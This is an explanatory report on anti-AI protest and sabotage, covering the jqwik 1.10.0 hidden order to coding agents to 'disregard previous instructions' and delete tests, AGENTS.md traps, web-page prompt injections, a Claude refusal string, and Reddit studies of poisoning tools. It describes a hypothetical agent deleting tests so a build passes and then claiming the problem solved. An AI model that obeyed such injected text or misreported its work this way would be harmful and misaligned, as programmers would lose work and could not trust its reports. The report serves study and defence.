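Link published version 1.10.0 on Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, on 25 May. It contained seven new lines of code that run with the user's tests and print a sentence telling the reader to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. The code then prints control codes that make a terminal erase the sentence, so someone watching the tests there doesn't see it. The control codes have no effect when software records the output instead of displaying it, so the sentence stays readable in log files, in the test panels of code editors and in the text that many coding agents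 receive.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test suite and reads the output to find the cause. Link's sentence appears in that output, between the number of tests run and the summary of results. A model that took it for an order from the user might delete the project's jqwik tests. Since a deleted test can't fail, the build might then pass, and the agent could report that it had solved the problem.

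Most projects use version control, which keeps earlier versions of their files, so the programmer could recover any test saved there but would lose newer work.

### How a user found it

*Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), an analysis by the security company Snyk, dates the discovery to 27 May. Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed an odd line in his project's automated test logs. The project already used jqwik, and Dependabot, a service that automatically proposes library updates, had brought in the new version. Batllet turned the compiled library back into readable code, found the commands that print the line and opened an issue on jqwik's GitHub page.

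At first he assumed that Link was testing whether agents obey stray text. He suggested that Link document the message, let users switch it off, or replace the order with a harmless one. He wrote that he was not asking Link to remove the feature.

Batllet had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He reported to Anthropic the same day that the agent flagged the sentence the first time it ran the tests, refused to obey it and traced it to the library. The agent also saved a note so that later sessions would recognise the sentence. Batllet suggested that Anthropic add it to its own tests of agents, so Link's protest may have given useful material to a company he opposes.

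The report covers one session with one model, Claude Opus 4.7, and other agents might have done worse. Link also used the stock phrase of prompt injection, an order to disregard previous instructions. If current defences work mainly by recognising familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues think, unusual wording would have been a harder test.

On 2 June Snyk judged, based on what people had reported, that the order had mostly failed. Herm-an (2026), an anonymous blogger, wrote in *The jqwik Bot Trap Was Perfect, and That’s the Problem* that agents had complied "enthusiastically" and that people had watched their tests vanish, but no confirmed case of a deletion supports this account.

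In the GitHub discussion, Link first asked whether he was talking to a person or a chatbot, according to OSnews, a technology site that sided with him. The site called Batllet's long posts AI-generated. One of its readers disagreed and found them respectful and clear, while another gave up after a couple of paragraphs. Other programmers called the message illegal or childish, and Link invited them to sue him. The issue closed a little over five hours after it opened. Batllet dropped jqwik from his project, and a co-maintainer of pgjdbc, the software that connects Java programs to PostgreSQL databases, said he would look elsewhere for property-based testing.

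### What Link disclosed and what he changed

Accounts differ on how much the original release notes revealed. Snyk reports that they did not mention the hidden behaviour. A comment by Batllet, which a reader reposted on OSnews, describes a line under "Breaking Change" that strongly discouraged using jqwik with coding agents. Both accounts can be right, because someone who read that line would have learned that Link disapproved of agents, but not that their agent would receive an instruction to delete files during the next test run.

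After the complaints, Link explained the message in the release notes and the user guide. He then stopped commenting. In an email that TechSpot quotes, he said he was "getting threats from many sides" and wanted to consult a lawyer first.

He also released version 1.10.1, which still includes a message for agents but no longer tells them to delete anything. Snyk reports that the message tells them not to use the library and to ignore jqwik's test results. It is now visible in a terminal unless the user chooses to hide it. Link had adopted two of Batllet's three suggestions, the documentation and the milder wording, within days of closing their argument.

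The new message is much less dangerous, but an agent that obeyed it could still ignore a bug jqwik found and give the programmer broken code that it describes as finished. A programmer who reads the test output can at least see the instruction and correct the agent.

### Link's reasons and Batllet's objection

Link had set out his views on generative AI in a blog post in November 2025, six months before the release. According to TechSpot, he argues that its harms outweigh its benefits, citing its energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and the unsettled question of how AI companies use other people's intellectual property. He also believes a software project is entitled to oppose the technology. When critics on GitHub accused him of deliberately destroying someone's work, he replied that this was a funny complaint from supporters of generative AI.

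Most of these harms come from the companies that build and run large models, but a message in test output affects programmers who use the finished product. If an agent deletes a week's worth of tests, the programmer loses that work, while the AI company loses almost nothing unless the programmer cancels a subscription. Batllet similarly told Link that he did not object to the "defensive intent", but that the harm would fall on the person whose work the agent destroyed, since the agent itself has no interests.

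HD Moore, an open-source veteran who runs the security company runZero, said the message "just seems mean". He objected that Link had hidden it and that it would probably affect more than jqwik, because the tests belong to the people who wrote them. A library's author can withdraw his own code, but jqwik tests are mostly the users' work and describe how their programs should behave.

The release may have worked better as a way of driving agents off the project than as an attack. Programmers who rely on agents now have a reason to choose another library, which is what Link wanted. But Batllet left because he no longer trusted the maintainer, and that reason applies equally to people who have never used an agent.

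### Protestware before jqwik

Long before coding agents existed, maintainers used their own packages to protest, sometimes by withdrawing them. In 2016 the developer of left-pad, a tiny JavaScript library, removed it from the public registry after a dispute over the name of another of his packages, and many projects that depended on left-pad stopped building. In 2019 the developer of chef-sugar withdrew it because the company Chef was selling software to the US immigration enforcement agency.

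Some maintainers have protested by releasing damaging new versions of their own software. In January 2022 the maintainer of colors and faker, two popular JavaScript libraries, sabotaged both after complaining that large companies profited from his unpaid work. Programs that loaded the new version of colors got stuck in an endless loop. Two months later, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the maintainer of node-ipc released code that overwrote files on computers whose internet addresses appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. That spring the maintainers of es5-ext, event-source-polyfill and styled-components also protested against the war, but their packages only displayed messages to developers or website visitors.

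jqwik resembles these banners in that its code only prints a sentence and touches no files, but the result of obeying that sentence would be closer to node-ipc. The banners were meant for people to read, whereas Link hid his message from people and addressed it to a program. Snyk calls the release the first clear case of a maintainer using prompt injection against the people who depend on his software.

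Like node-ipc, jqwik 1.10.0 targeted a group that could include people who agreed with the protest. Because node-ipc selected its targets by internet address, it could destroy the files of a Russian who opposed the war. Link's message targeted users of coding agents, so it could affect a programmer who shared his worries about AI but whose employer required an agent.

### Why security checks miss a sentence

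Many companies run automatic scanners on new versions of the libraries they use. The scanners look for obfuscated text and for behavior common in malicious packages, such as running code during installation, contacting the network or writing to files. Version 1.10.0 had none of these features. It made the same system calls as version 1.9 and added only 68 characters of plain English and some codes for erasing a line.

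Provenance checks didn't help either, because they confirm only that a package came from the project whose name it carries. Under a framework called SLSA, for example, a project keeps a verifiable record of which source code went into a release and which system built it. The record can reveal that an intruder swapped the file. But Link was the legitimate maintainer, and he made the change in public and released it in the usual way. Batllet compared the published library with the published source and found that they matched.

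Anyone who read the source could have found the message, since Link had named the function `printMessageForCodingAgents`. He left the code readable and hid only its output, whereas malware authors usually try to make their code hard to read. But few users examine every change in a library, and a small update to one they use only for testing gets less attention than most.

A scanner could search for the sentence itself, as Snyk advises affected users to do with their logs. This works for a known message, but new ones are much harder to find because there are countless ways to word an order and ordinary software is full of instructions. For example, an error message may legitimately tell a programmer to delete a temporary folder or install a missing package. Agents also read source code comments and warnings about outdated functions, and a maintainer could put an order in either.

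The case has no obvious place in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. CVE mostly records mistakes, but Link's sentence was deliberate, and the weakness it exploits is in the agent, not in jqwik. Snyk notes that security specialists have not agreed whether a maintainer's planted prompt counts as a vulnerability.

Yet the sentence gave Link little power he didn't already have. A library runs on the user's computer, generally with the user's permissions, so its maintainer could program it to delete files. That code would work every time, without depending on a model's mistake. A printed sentence can harm only someone whose agent reads the output, follows it and has permission to delete. The agent, rather than the library, would also do the deleting, and much of the argument over jqwik was about whether that makes a moral difference.

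### Malware, speech or the user's own fault

People who called the release malware stressed that Link had hidden the message. Several OSnews readers compared it to the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that someone helped maintain for years before adding code that gave secret access to other people's computers. The comparison is exaggerated, since printing a sentence gives Link no access to anything. But it does help explain why Batllet lost trust, because he had accepted an update to a testing tool whose maintainer had hidden part of its behaviour from anyone watching a terminal.

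Link's defenders replied that he had only published words. They argued that a person who runs an agent has chosen to let ordinary text trigger actions and should take responsibility for the result. One of them said that if an employee read "delete all jqwik tests and code" in a log and promptly did so, the company would retrain the employee and nobody would call jqwik malware. Critics answered that giving an order to a tool you expect to obey is different from shouting it at a person who will probably laugh.

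The employee comparison is a good argument against giving agents free rein but a weaker defence of Link, because the sentence served its stated purpose only if some agents failed to behave like a sensible employee. Link also hid the sentence from the people best placed to notice and stop an agent's mistake. His phrase "openly communicated resistance" fits version 1.10.1, which had a visible message and full documentation, far better than the version he was defending when he used it.

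An OSnews article argued that people who let an AI tool add someone else's code to their work without knowing what the code does are to blame for any trouble that follows. That isn't what happened to Batllet, whose project was already using jqwik when the message arrived in an update. He was also one of the few people who did check what the code did. The argument would put nearly all users at fault, because hardly anyone reads all the code in the libraries they depend on. One reader pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse a hidden program that mines cryptocurrency.

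Another defender compared the message to repossession, since it asked only for the removal of jqwik and the code that relied on it. But the tests belong to the user, as HD Moore pointed out.

Link publishes jqwik under the Eclipse Public License, which lets people use the software for any purpose. Some readers concluded that he should not punish a use he had permitted, and that he should have chosen a licence that forbids AI. But such a licence would not be open source under the usual definition, which rules out discrimination against fields of activity. A defender answered that language models break the licence first, by reproducing licensed code without the notices the licence requires.

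Even if that is true, the message was a poor way to enforce the licence. An agent that runs someone's jqwik tests isn't copying jqwik's source code, and a company that trains a model on the source doesn't have to run the tests, so it would not trigger the message. Courts may still disagree with both sides about who is responsible for a deletion.

### Traps for code that nobody has read

The maintainers of NetworkManager and systemd also leave messages for coding agents, but they ask for something harmless. NetworkManager handles network connections on many Linux computers, and systemd starts and supervises other programs on most of them. Both projects accept code from outside contributors, and their maintainers worry about AI-written contributions because a patch that took its author two minutes may leave a maintainer responsible for the code for years (Churchill, 2026, *Open source set a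 trap in the file the agent obeys*).

These projects put their messages in AGENTS.md, a file that tells coding agents how to behave in a software project. Most of what these files contain is mundane. An earlier version of systemd's *AGENTS.md* gives the exact commands for building and testing the software, forbids agents to invent their own, and refers to a project policy on disclosing the use of AI. It also forbids them to shorten test output, because the full text helps diagnose failures. This is sensible advice, but it also means an agent will read every line a library prints.

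NetworkManager uses a rare word as a trap. Josephine Pfeiffer, one of its maintainers, added a line requiring bots to include "biblioklept", which means a book thief, in any commit message (the note that describes a change), merge request or reply to a reviewer they write. Hardly anyone would use the word by chance when discussing network software, so the project's automated checks can search for it. The word is presumably also a dig at how AI companies obtained their training data.

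The systemd maintainers added their rule in a test version of release 262. The rule requires an agent that changes any source file to put a note at the top of the project's README, asking the contributor to delete the note to confirm they have reviewed the change. If the note is still there when the contribution arrives, probably nobody reviewed the change before submitting it.

Neither trap is really sabotage by the definition used here. The agent can do its work just as well, and Churchill reports that neither project is trying to ban AI. The traps also catch different people, as the table shows.

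| What the contributor does | NetworkManager's word | systemd's note |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an agent do everything and submits the result unread | Appears in the message | Stays in the README |
| Lets an agent write the code and message, and reviews both with care | Appears unless the contributor deletes it | The contributor deletes it, as intended |
| Lets an agent write the code but writes the message personally | Does not appear | Appears until the contributor deletes it |
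| Deletes the marker without reading the code | Does not appear | Does not appear |
| Uses an agent that never reads or follows AGENTS.md | Does not appear | Does not appear |

The word therefore detects AI-written messages, while the note is meant to detect a lack of human review. Both are less likely to produce false accusations than software that tries to recognise AI writing by its style, which often flags text that people wrote themselves. A contributor writing without an agent would almost never use "biblioklept" by accident. But a missing marker doesn't show that the contributor worked without an agent, because the agent may have skipped the file or the contributor may have deleted the line in seconds.

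Churchill argues that the traps leave an agent no good option, because an agent that ignores the file breaks the project's rules. But the maintainers can't see when this happens, which was their original problem. He gives no figures for how many contributions either trap has caught. Such a count would reflect the number of careless contributors more than the total number who use AI, and it would probably fall as people learned about the traps.

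### The same obedience in other hands

Churchill takes the traps as proof that whoever writes an instruction file can steer the agent that reads it. An attacker could use the file to tell an agent to leak a password as easily as Pfeiffer used it to ask for an odd word.

He is right about the danger, but the traps don't suggest that an agent would also follow jqwik's message. Developers build coding agents to follow AGENTS.md, so an agent that writes "biblioklept" is working as designed. Test output is supposed to be information, so an agent that followed instructions in it would be malfunctioning. Claude Code refused in Batllet's project, but it might still do whatever an instruction file tells it.

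In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026). The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any of the code ran, but it could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files took control of OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

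An agent may even follow instructions that nobody planted. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on Israeli researchers who scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. They collected 8,265 text files that the sites had published for AI tools to read. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, referred to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that sent a response when a computer ran them. The first response came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen followed. The tools involved included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

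The companies' own websites had sent agents to package names that anyone could have registered. A thief could have registered them first, without needing to write any instructions.

Churchill recommends treating a stranger's AGENTS.md like any other untrusted text. His company's agents may follow harmless guidance in such a file, but separate code that the file cannot alter decides what they can install, send or change. Under this arrangement, an agent would still write "biblioklept" in its message to NetworkManager, but it could not install a package its owner had not approved.

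Permissions are less useful against an instruction like the one in jqwik 1.10.0. Snyk suggests restricting an agent's ability to write files while tests are running, but the agent reads the results afterwards, when it needs to write files again to repair the code. Agents also delete outdated tests as part of their normal work. The owner can require the agent to ask before deleting anything, which causes more interruptions, or can save every change to version control before the agent starts.

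## Web pages that address AI agents

AI agents that browse the web can come across instructions on any page, not only in software projects. Google concluded from its April 2026 scan that most of those writing such messages were individuals experimenting or joking. It is harder to establish how many were protesting, because scans record the instructions in a message and researchers mostly have to guess why someone wrote them.

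### How Google looked for the messages

Google searched Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, which each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first picked out pages with typical wordings, such as an order to ignore instructions or a sentence addressed to AI readers. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

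The later steps were needed because most pages with these wordings only discuss prompt injection, and even a warning can look like an attack. For example, *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins with a "Directive for AI agents" not to follow the commands it discusses.

The scan left out most social media, since Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or bar crawlers. Google plans to study those sites separately. The scan therefore probably missed some protest. Securelist's *What is prompt injection?*, a 2024 study by the security company Kaspersky, found that people who object to AI were adding such messages to their social media profiles and personal websites.

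### What the messages ask for

Google's example of a prank was an invisible request in a page's source code for AI assistants to change their tone. Its example of helpful guidance was from a site whose author wanted AI summaries of the page to include relevant context. Google considers this guidance benign, but notes that a similar message could add false information or send readers to another site. The messages meant to manipulate search results promoted one business over others, and the most elaborate seemed to come from automated marketing software.

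Many of the deterrents are requests that AI systems not crawl the site. One instead sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, much like a crawler tarpit. The attempts to steal data were crude, and the one Google showed was a site owner's experiment. The destructive example was one of the file-deleting commands.

Google did not publish how many messages fell into each category. The only figure it gave, a 32 percent rise in malicious cases, is hard to interpret without a starting number. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would be 32 percent, as would a rise from 25,000 to 33,000. The figure is also a poor measure of protest, because the malicious category covers theft and destruction but not deterrents or pranks.

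For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues used 3,963 phrases to search for messages to AI systems across 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches were real messages to AI systems. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000.

The team then used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet, to find more examples, bringing the total to 15,387 messages on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). The table shows what the researchers thought the messages were for. Some messages have more than one label, so the rows add up to more than the total.

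| Apparent aim | Messages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

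Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. These traps were still rare in October 2025, at one page in 124,000. The true rate is higher, because the search behind this figure could find only known phrases and would miss many messages in other languages, as well as any site that shows its message only to AI agents.

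### Messages are not people

These counts do not reliably show how many people wrote the messages. One pattern, an instruction to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, so about half of the hosts may have got their message from a single piece of software or a setting that people copied. Another pattern appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. A single host can also carry messages from many authors, as on a jobs site where employers each add a message to their own advertisement.

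In the Common Crawl data, site operators were responsible for 81 percent of the messages. Contributors such as advertisers wrote most of the rest, and fewer than 2 percent were in comments or other posts by visitors. The messages were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones. This fits Google's account of individual site owners writing the messages. Many of them were evidently doing more than a quick experiment, since 66 percent of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had a message then.

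The practice seems to have spread partly as a joke. *Hidden prompts in HTML*, by a company that collects data about websites, reports that the number of sites with the best-known phrase was stable until June 2024, jumped in July and kept growing through 2025. Securelist's explanation is that the phrase became a meme that summer, as social media users ordered suspected bots to write poems about tangerines, and some used it to insult real people. This fits the timing better than the company's own explanation, the spread of AI browsers, because the two browsers it names, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet, came out only in 2025.

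### The security companies' reports

Security companies describe a more dangerous web than Google does. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" weaponizing the technique, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Forcepoint, 22 April 2026) reaches the same conclusion. Both companies sell products that they say protect against these messages, so they have an interest in making the threat look serious. Google also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI agents and wants customers to trust them.

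Unit 42 classified 28.6 percent of its cases as attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2 percent as data destruction and 9.5 percent as attempts to get past AI content moderation, but it does not give the number of cases. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, the category closest to data destruction is command injection, which accounts for only 1 percent of messages. The two sources use different definitions and different samples. Unit 42 drew on its own security monitoring, which probably picks up more suspicious sites than a general crawl.

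Unit 42 rates the severity of a message by its author's apparent intent and the harm that would follow if an agent obeyed, because it has little information about which messages succeed. It therefore rates an order to delete a database "critical" even if no agent would carry it out. Its main example is a scam advertisement for military glasses, on a page with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled a deployed ad-checking system.

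Some of these pages are plainly the work of criminals. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes fake documentation for a programming library that tells agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler traced it to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar website. One of these sites, which tries to make agents buy running shoes, was also among Unit 42's twelve cases. The motive is easier to identify here than in most cases because someone receives the payment.

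In less obvious cases, the same wording appears on several unrelated sites, which Sewani also takes as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". But people also copy jokes and protests from one another, and one blogger's message spread this way.

### A blogger's cabbages

In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, the blogger Eric Bailey describes feeling numb when he learned that OpenAI had taken his writing without permission. He considers robots.txt a social contract that AI companies have deliberately broken, and he expects them to get around any block on their crawlers' addresses. He therefore decided to end each blog post with a hidden message asking a language model to print the word "cabbage" an enormous number of times. He hoped this would cost the AI company money and perhaps crash the model.

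Bailey took the idea from Nightshade and compares his approach to the Luddites'. He argues that if enough people made web data unreliable, companies might have to ask permission before using it. He admits he doesn't know whether the message will work, calls it a drop in the bucket and feels some guilt about the energy it could waste. The message is a clear case of AI sabotage as protest because it has a stated grievance and a demand, and he doesn't expect to profit from it.

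The scans classify the message differently. Unit 42 lists it as "minor resource exhaustion" and includes the address of one of Bailey's posts among its "indicators of compromise", the traces that help defenders recognise an attack. Khodayari and colleagues quote the same sentence as an example of system disruption, which they count as offensive rather than defensive. Both labels reasonably describe the instruction, but neither conveys Bailey's reasons, which he had published on the same website.

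Others soon took up his idea. The web-development blog Go Make Things added a similar message to every page. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, a commentary that reuses Bailey's title, Andy Bell wrote that his own publication would probably do something similar. Anyone who later scanned the web and found the same sentence on several sites could easily mistake these bloggers for a coordinated group of attackers. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 patterns accounted for 95 percent of the messages, but they state that their data does not show coordination.

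### Telling a protest from a prank or an attack

Some messages include their own explanation. Khodayari and colleagues quote one that forbids AI companies to train on the page and then tells the model to delete itself. Another asks AI systems not to learn from a song but to stream it billions of times, presumably to earn the musician royalties. A third orders the model to return random numbers and says that anyone who trains on the site gives up all their intellectual property to the public. All three are partly jokes, but they are also obviously complaints about AI companies.

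Most messages are shorter and give no reason. The 4,093 messages that restrict the use of personal information or copyrighted work are probably the study's closest count of objectors. But this category may include people who want to keep a home address out of a chatbot and have nothing against AI in general, and it excludes Bailey's message. Employers who want to spot automated job applications use much the same wording as people who want to embarrass a bot. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a newer study of hidden text on GitHub, also covers projects that use such text to coordinate their own agents.

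Securelist found in 2024 that protest messages were usually visible, and assumed that most were there to tell human visitors what the author thought of AI. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, about 87 percent of all messages were invisible to an ordinary visitor. But a hidden message doesn't prove that its writer wanted AI systems to obey it, since it could also be a joke for programmers who read source code.

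One of the ten cases in Sewani's report is a hidden notice saying that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. It tells them to write the user a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls the claim false and classifies the notice as an attack meant to silence the AI. But people who run a website usually own the copyright in what they write there, and Sewani offers no evidence that the site's owner didn't own it here. The notice is not obviously deceptive, though it may well be sabotage, because it makes an AI tool less useful to the person asking about the page.

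Destructive commands are the hardest to judge. In 2024 Securelist found one that would delete everything on a computer and listed it under protest. It took the command for a joke because it thought the idea of a model with both internet access and full control of a computer was too naive to be serious. Two years later, Sewani treated a similar command, visible on a web page, as an attempt to destroy someone's backups. The wording had hardly changed, but by then coding agents that can browse the web and run commands had become common.

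Unit 42 describes a page whose hidden text tells AI systems to stop scraping, and also to erase all files and crash the machine. The author may have been angry at AI companies, but the commands could just as well reach an assistant that someone had asked to summarise the page. If the assistant obeyed, that person would lose their files whatever the author's motive.

### The string that stopped Claude

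For a few months in 2026, site owners had a more dependable way to stop Claude, one that didn't rely on the model following an instruction. Anthropic's documentation included a string of characters that made Claude break off its response. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string let developers test how their software would cope if Claude refused partway through an answer. The string could also stop Claude when it appeared in a document or web page that Claude was reading.

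*of agents and refusals* (2026), a personal web page dated 13 February, contains the string and says it had "made the rounds" a couple of days earlier. The blogger Aphyr put it on every page of a blog, hoping to reduce AI-written spam. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of the pages, Aphyr got a notice that safety filters had paused the chat. Readers who asked Claude to summarize the blog could have gotten the same notice.

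Someone also put the string on the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent called Tom, with a comment that it was time to test the "claude killswitch". *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), an account dated 9 March and published in the agent's name, reports that every scheduled task that fetched the page stopped without an error message, and that finding the cause took twelve hours. The commenter could have been a Wikipedia editor who objected to AI agents or someone who was merely curious. Either way, the delay mainly affected the person who ran the agent, not Anthropic.

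Sewani found what was probably the same string in a page comment labelled "AI funnies". The report treats the string as fake and the label as a disguise, but Frichette confirms that a string of that name was real, so the label may have been accurate. Frichette also mentions malware that used the technique, presumably to stop Claude from analysing it. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its system so that the string no longer stopped Claude.

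## Who takes part, why, and how widespread it is

Most of the messages that scans find on web pages include no reason, but the people behind the better-known tactics have usually said what they object to. Their objections vary widely, and many of these people would accept AI on other terms. The number of people who act on these objections is harder to establish, because most figures are counts of posts, downloads or survey answers instead of acts of sabotage.

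### What participants object to

Artists object mainly to companies training models on their work without consent, and to the imitations that result. In January 2023, two months before the release of the cloaking tool Glaze, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, over copyright. Zhang and colleagues found that posts in Reddit communities that argue about AI roughly quadrupled that month, from a small base. Even people who like AI art seem to respect the artists' objection. The researchers found 14 posts criticising cloaking tools in communities that support AI. Six expressed doubt that the tools work, and none opposed their use in principle.

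Many site owners, including Nagy, object to the load on their servers. A warning published by Algorithmic Sabotage calls AI scrapers "persistent and aggressive" even towards sites that serve only static pages. Some software maintainers, such as Link, reject generative AI on ethical grounds, while the maintainers of NetworkManager and systemd only want contributors to read the code they submit. The members of Poison Fountain fear machine intelligence itself, which they call a threat to the human species.

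Workers who fear for their jobs have started to sabotage the AI systems that employers build from workers' knowledge. In China, a 24-year-old engineer named Zhou Tianyi wrote colleague.skill in four hours, a tool for turning a colleague's know-how into something an AI agent can use. Within a week of its going viral, someone released anti-distillation.skill, which replaces the important insights in the documents employees hand over with "correct but useless nonsense", while the employee keeps the real version. Caixin Global's *When employees leave, their AI clones carry on working* (2026) reports that anti-distillation.skill attracted over 4 million views, but views don't show how many employers received a doctored document. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, only withholds knowledge, by helping workers identify the skills that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgement, and keep those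 to themselves. Anti-distillation.skill counts as sabotage because it makes the employer's agent worse.

Global Neighbours, which carries the same story, quotes Xu Kejia, a Stanford student who wrote animation scripts as an intern at a Chinese technology company. She found that her real task was teaching AI to write the scripts, and said that "perhaps the first to become obsolete will be those who trained it". The article does not say that she sabotaged anything, but these tools address the fear she describes.

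These differences matter to AI companies, which could meet some of the objections but not others. A licence might satisfy an artist, and a slower crawler might satisfy someone with a small server, but neither would satisfy a person who thinks the technology should not exist.

### The Algorithmic Sabotage Research Group

Some participants see sabotage as part of a wider political struggle. The Algorithmic Sabotage Research Group, which published the warning about scrapers, describes itself as a "conspiratorial, aesthetico-political, practice-led research framework" and wants to use art and activism to disrupt algorithmic systems of power. Its *Manifesto on "Algorithmic Sabotage"*, dated Athens, May 2024, consists of ten statements.

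The manifesto calls sabotage "techno-disobedience" and denies that it comes from a dislike of technology. It draws on feminist, anti-fascist and decolonial politics to attack what it calls the "algorithmic empire", citing carbon emissions and the concentration of control. According to one statement, the first step "is not technological but political". The group's home page advertises assemblies and a series of private workshops on sabotage and self-organisation.

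The group's list of tools, last updated in January 2025, is much narrower than these aims. Its ten entries, which include Nepenthes and Iocaine, all generate nonsense text, serve it to crawlers, or manipulate crawler requests in some other way. At least six use the same word-counting method as those two mazes. None is designed for images or AI agents. Mazes are also somewhat at odds with the complaint about carbon emissions, since a crawler uses electricity as it keeps fetching worthless pages.

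The group publicised the two best-known tools on its list but did not write them. The list describes the methods as intentionally malicious and warns readers not to use them without understanding the consequences. Neither the list nor the manifesto indicates how many people belong to the group or have used its recommendations.

### What people discuss on Reddit

Many more people dislike AI than try to damage it. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 46 percent of registered US voters viewed AI negatively and 26 percent positively. For the first large study of what people online propose to do about AI, Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 15 June 2026. Twenty-one of these communities, which the researchers call polarized, exist to oppose,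 support or argue about AI. The other four, such as r/ChatGPT, discuss AI in general.

The researchers searched the posts for the names of 46 known tools and actions, along with general terms such as "boycott". They then used a language model to filter the 23,913 matches, which left 3,312 posts about anti-AI actions, or about 0.36 percent of the whole collection. A post counted if it proposed, shared or announced an action, asked how to use a tool, or discussed one in some detail, even if the person posting had not taken any action.

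About half of these posts came from the polarized communities. Of those, 55.8 percent concerned actions against crawling or training data, most often image cloaking. In the general communities, more than half of the posts were about detecting AI-written text, often in schoolwork. Data poisoning accounted for only 4.6 percent of all the actions, or 151 posts, and 59 of those came from Poison Fountain's own subreddit. Counting every mention of Nightshade as poisoning instead of cloaking would raise poisoning's share to at most 19 percent.

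In the anti-AI communities, 58.8 percent of posts about cloaking, poisoning and crawler tarpits discussed the tools without recommending them, while 30.7 percent urged people to use them and 7.5 percent gave instructions.

The researchers also read the comments to find people who said they had used a tool. They examined 465 threads about nine tools and found 57 in which somebody claimed to have deployed one. The table converts their percentages into numbers of threads. Some threads mention several tools, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

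| Tool | Threads | Threads with a claimed deployment | Threads with scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | 252 | 25 | 195 |
| Glaze | 214 | 21 | 167 |
| Poison Fountain | 45 | 12 | 13 |
| GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text | 44 | 1 | 26 |
| robots.txt | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Miasma, which relays Poison Fountain's output | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloudflare's blocking | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Nepenthes | 6 | 1 | 6 |
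| Iocaine | 1 | 0 | 1 |

GPTZero, robots.txt and Cloudflare's blocking are not sabotage. They account for at most 11 of the 57 threads, so in at least 46 someone claims to have used one of the other six tools. The researchers did not check most of these claims.

### Whether the people who act are the abusive ones

The researchers classified 30.0 percent of posts in the polarized communities as toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in the general communities. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.

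After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how much people posted and for the community they posted in most, people who posted about an anti-AI action had 31 percent lower odds of having posted something toxic than others. Before the adjustment, their rate was higher. Of the 2,464 people who posted about an action, 27.4 percent had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4 percent of all authors. But people who post more have more chances to do both, and some communities are more toxic than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adjusted odds are lower because many of the posts about actions simply exchange information about a tool.

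This finding is about people who discuss anti-AI actions, including those who want to catch students cheating, not saboteurs specifically. It also relies on a language model to judge what is toxic, and the model's judgements agreed well but not perfectly with those of human readers.

### What the Reddit counts leave out

The keyword search found nearly all the posts about image cloaks and crawler tarpits, because those tools have distinctive names. It missed most actions without a named tool, such as opting out of training. When the researchers checked 2,000 random posts it had skipped, 31 described an action. At that rate, the search would have missed about 14,000 such posts across the 25 communities. The percentages for cloaking and poisoning therefore apply only to actions the search could find.

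The study also covers only Reddit, although artists and AI users argue on X and Discord too. Its 25 communities do not include r/poisonai, the group behind the rabies story. The search would probably have missed a satirical post about Vance's death anyway, because such a post names no tool.

The number of Reddit threads can greatly understate how many people use a tool, because an artist can cloak a picture without telling anyone. Only 25 threads contain a claim to have used Nightshade, yet it has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. But a popular thread can also make a tool look widely used when most of its participants are only curious, so the counts are neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of saboteurs.

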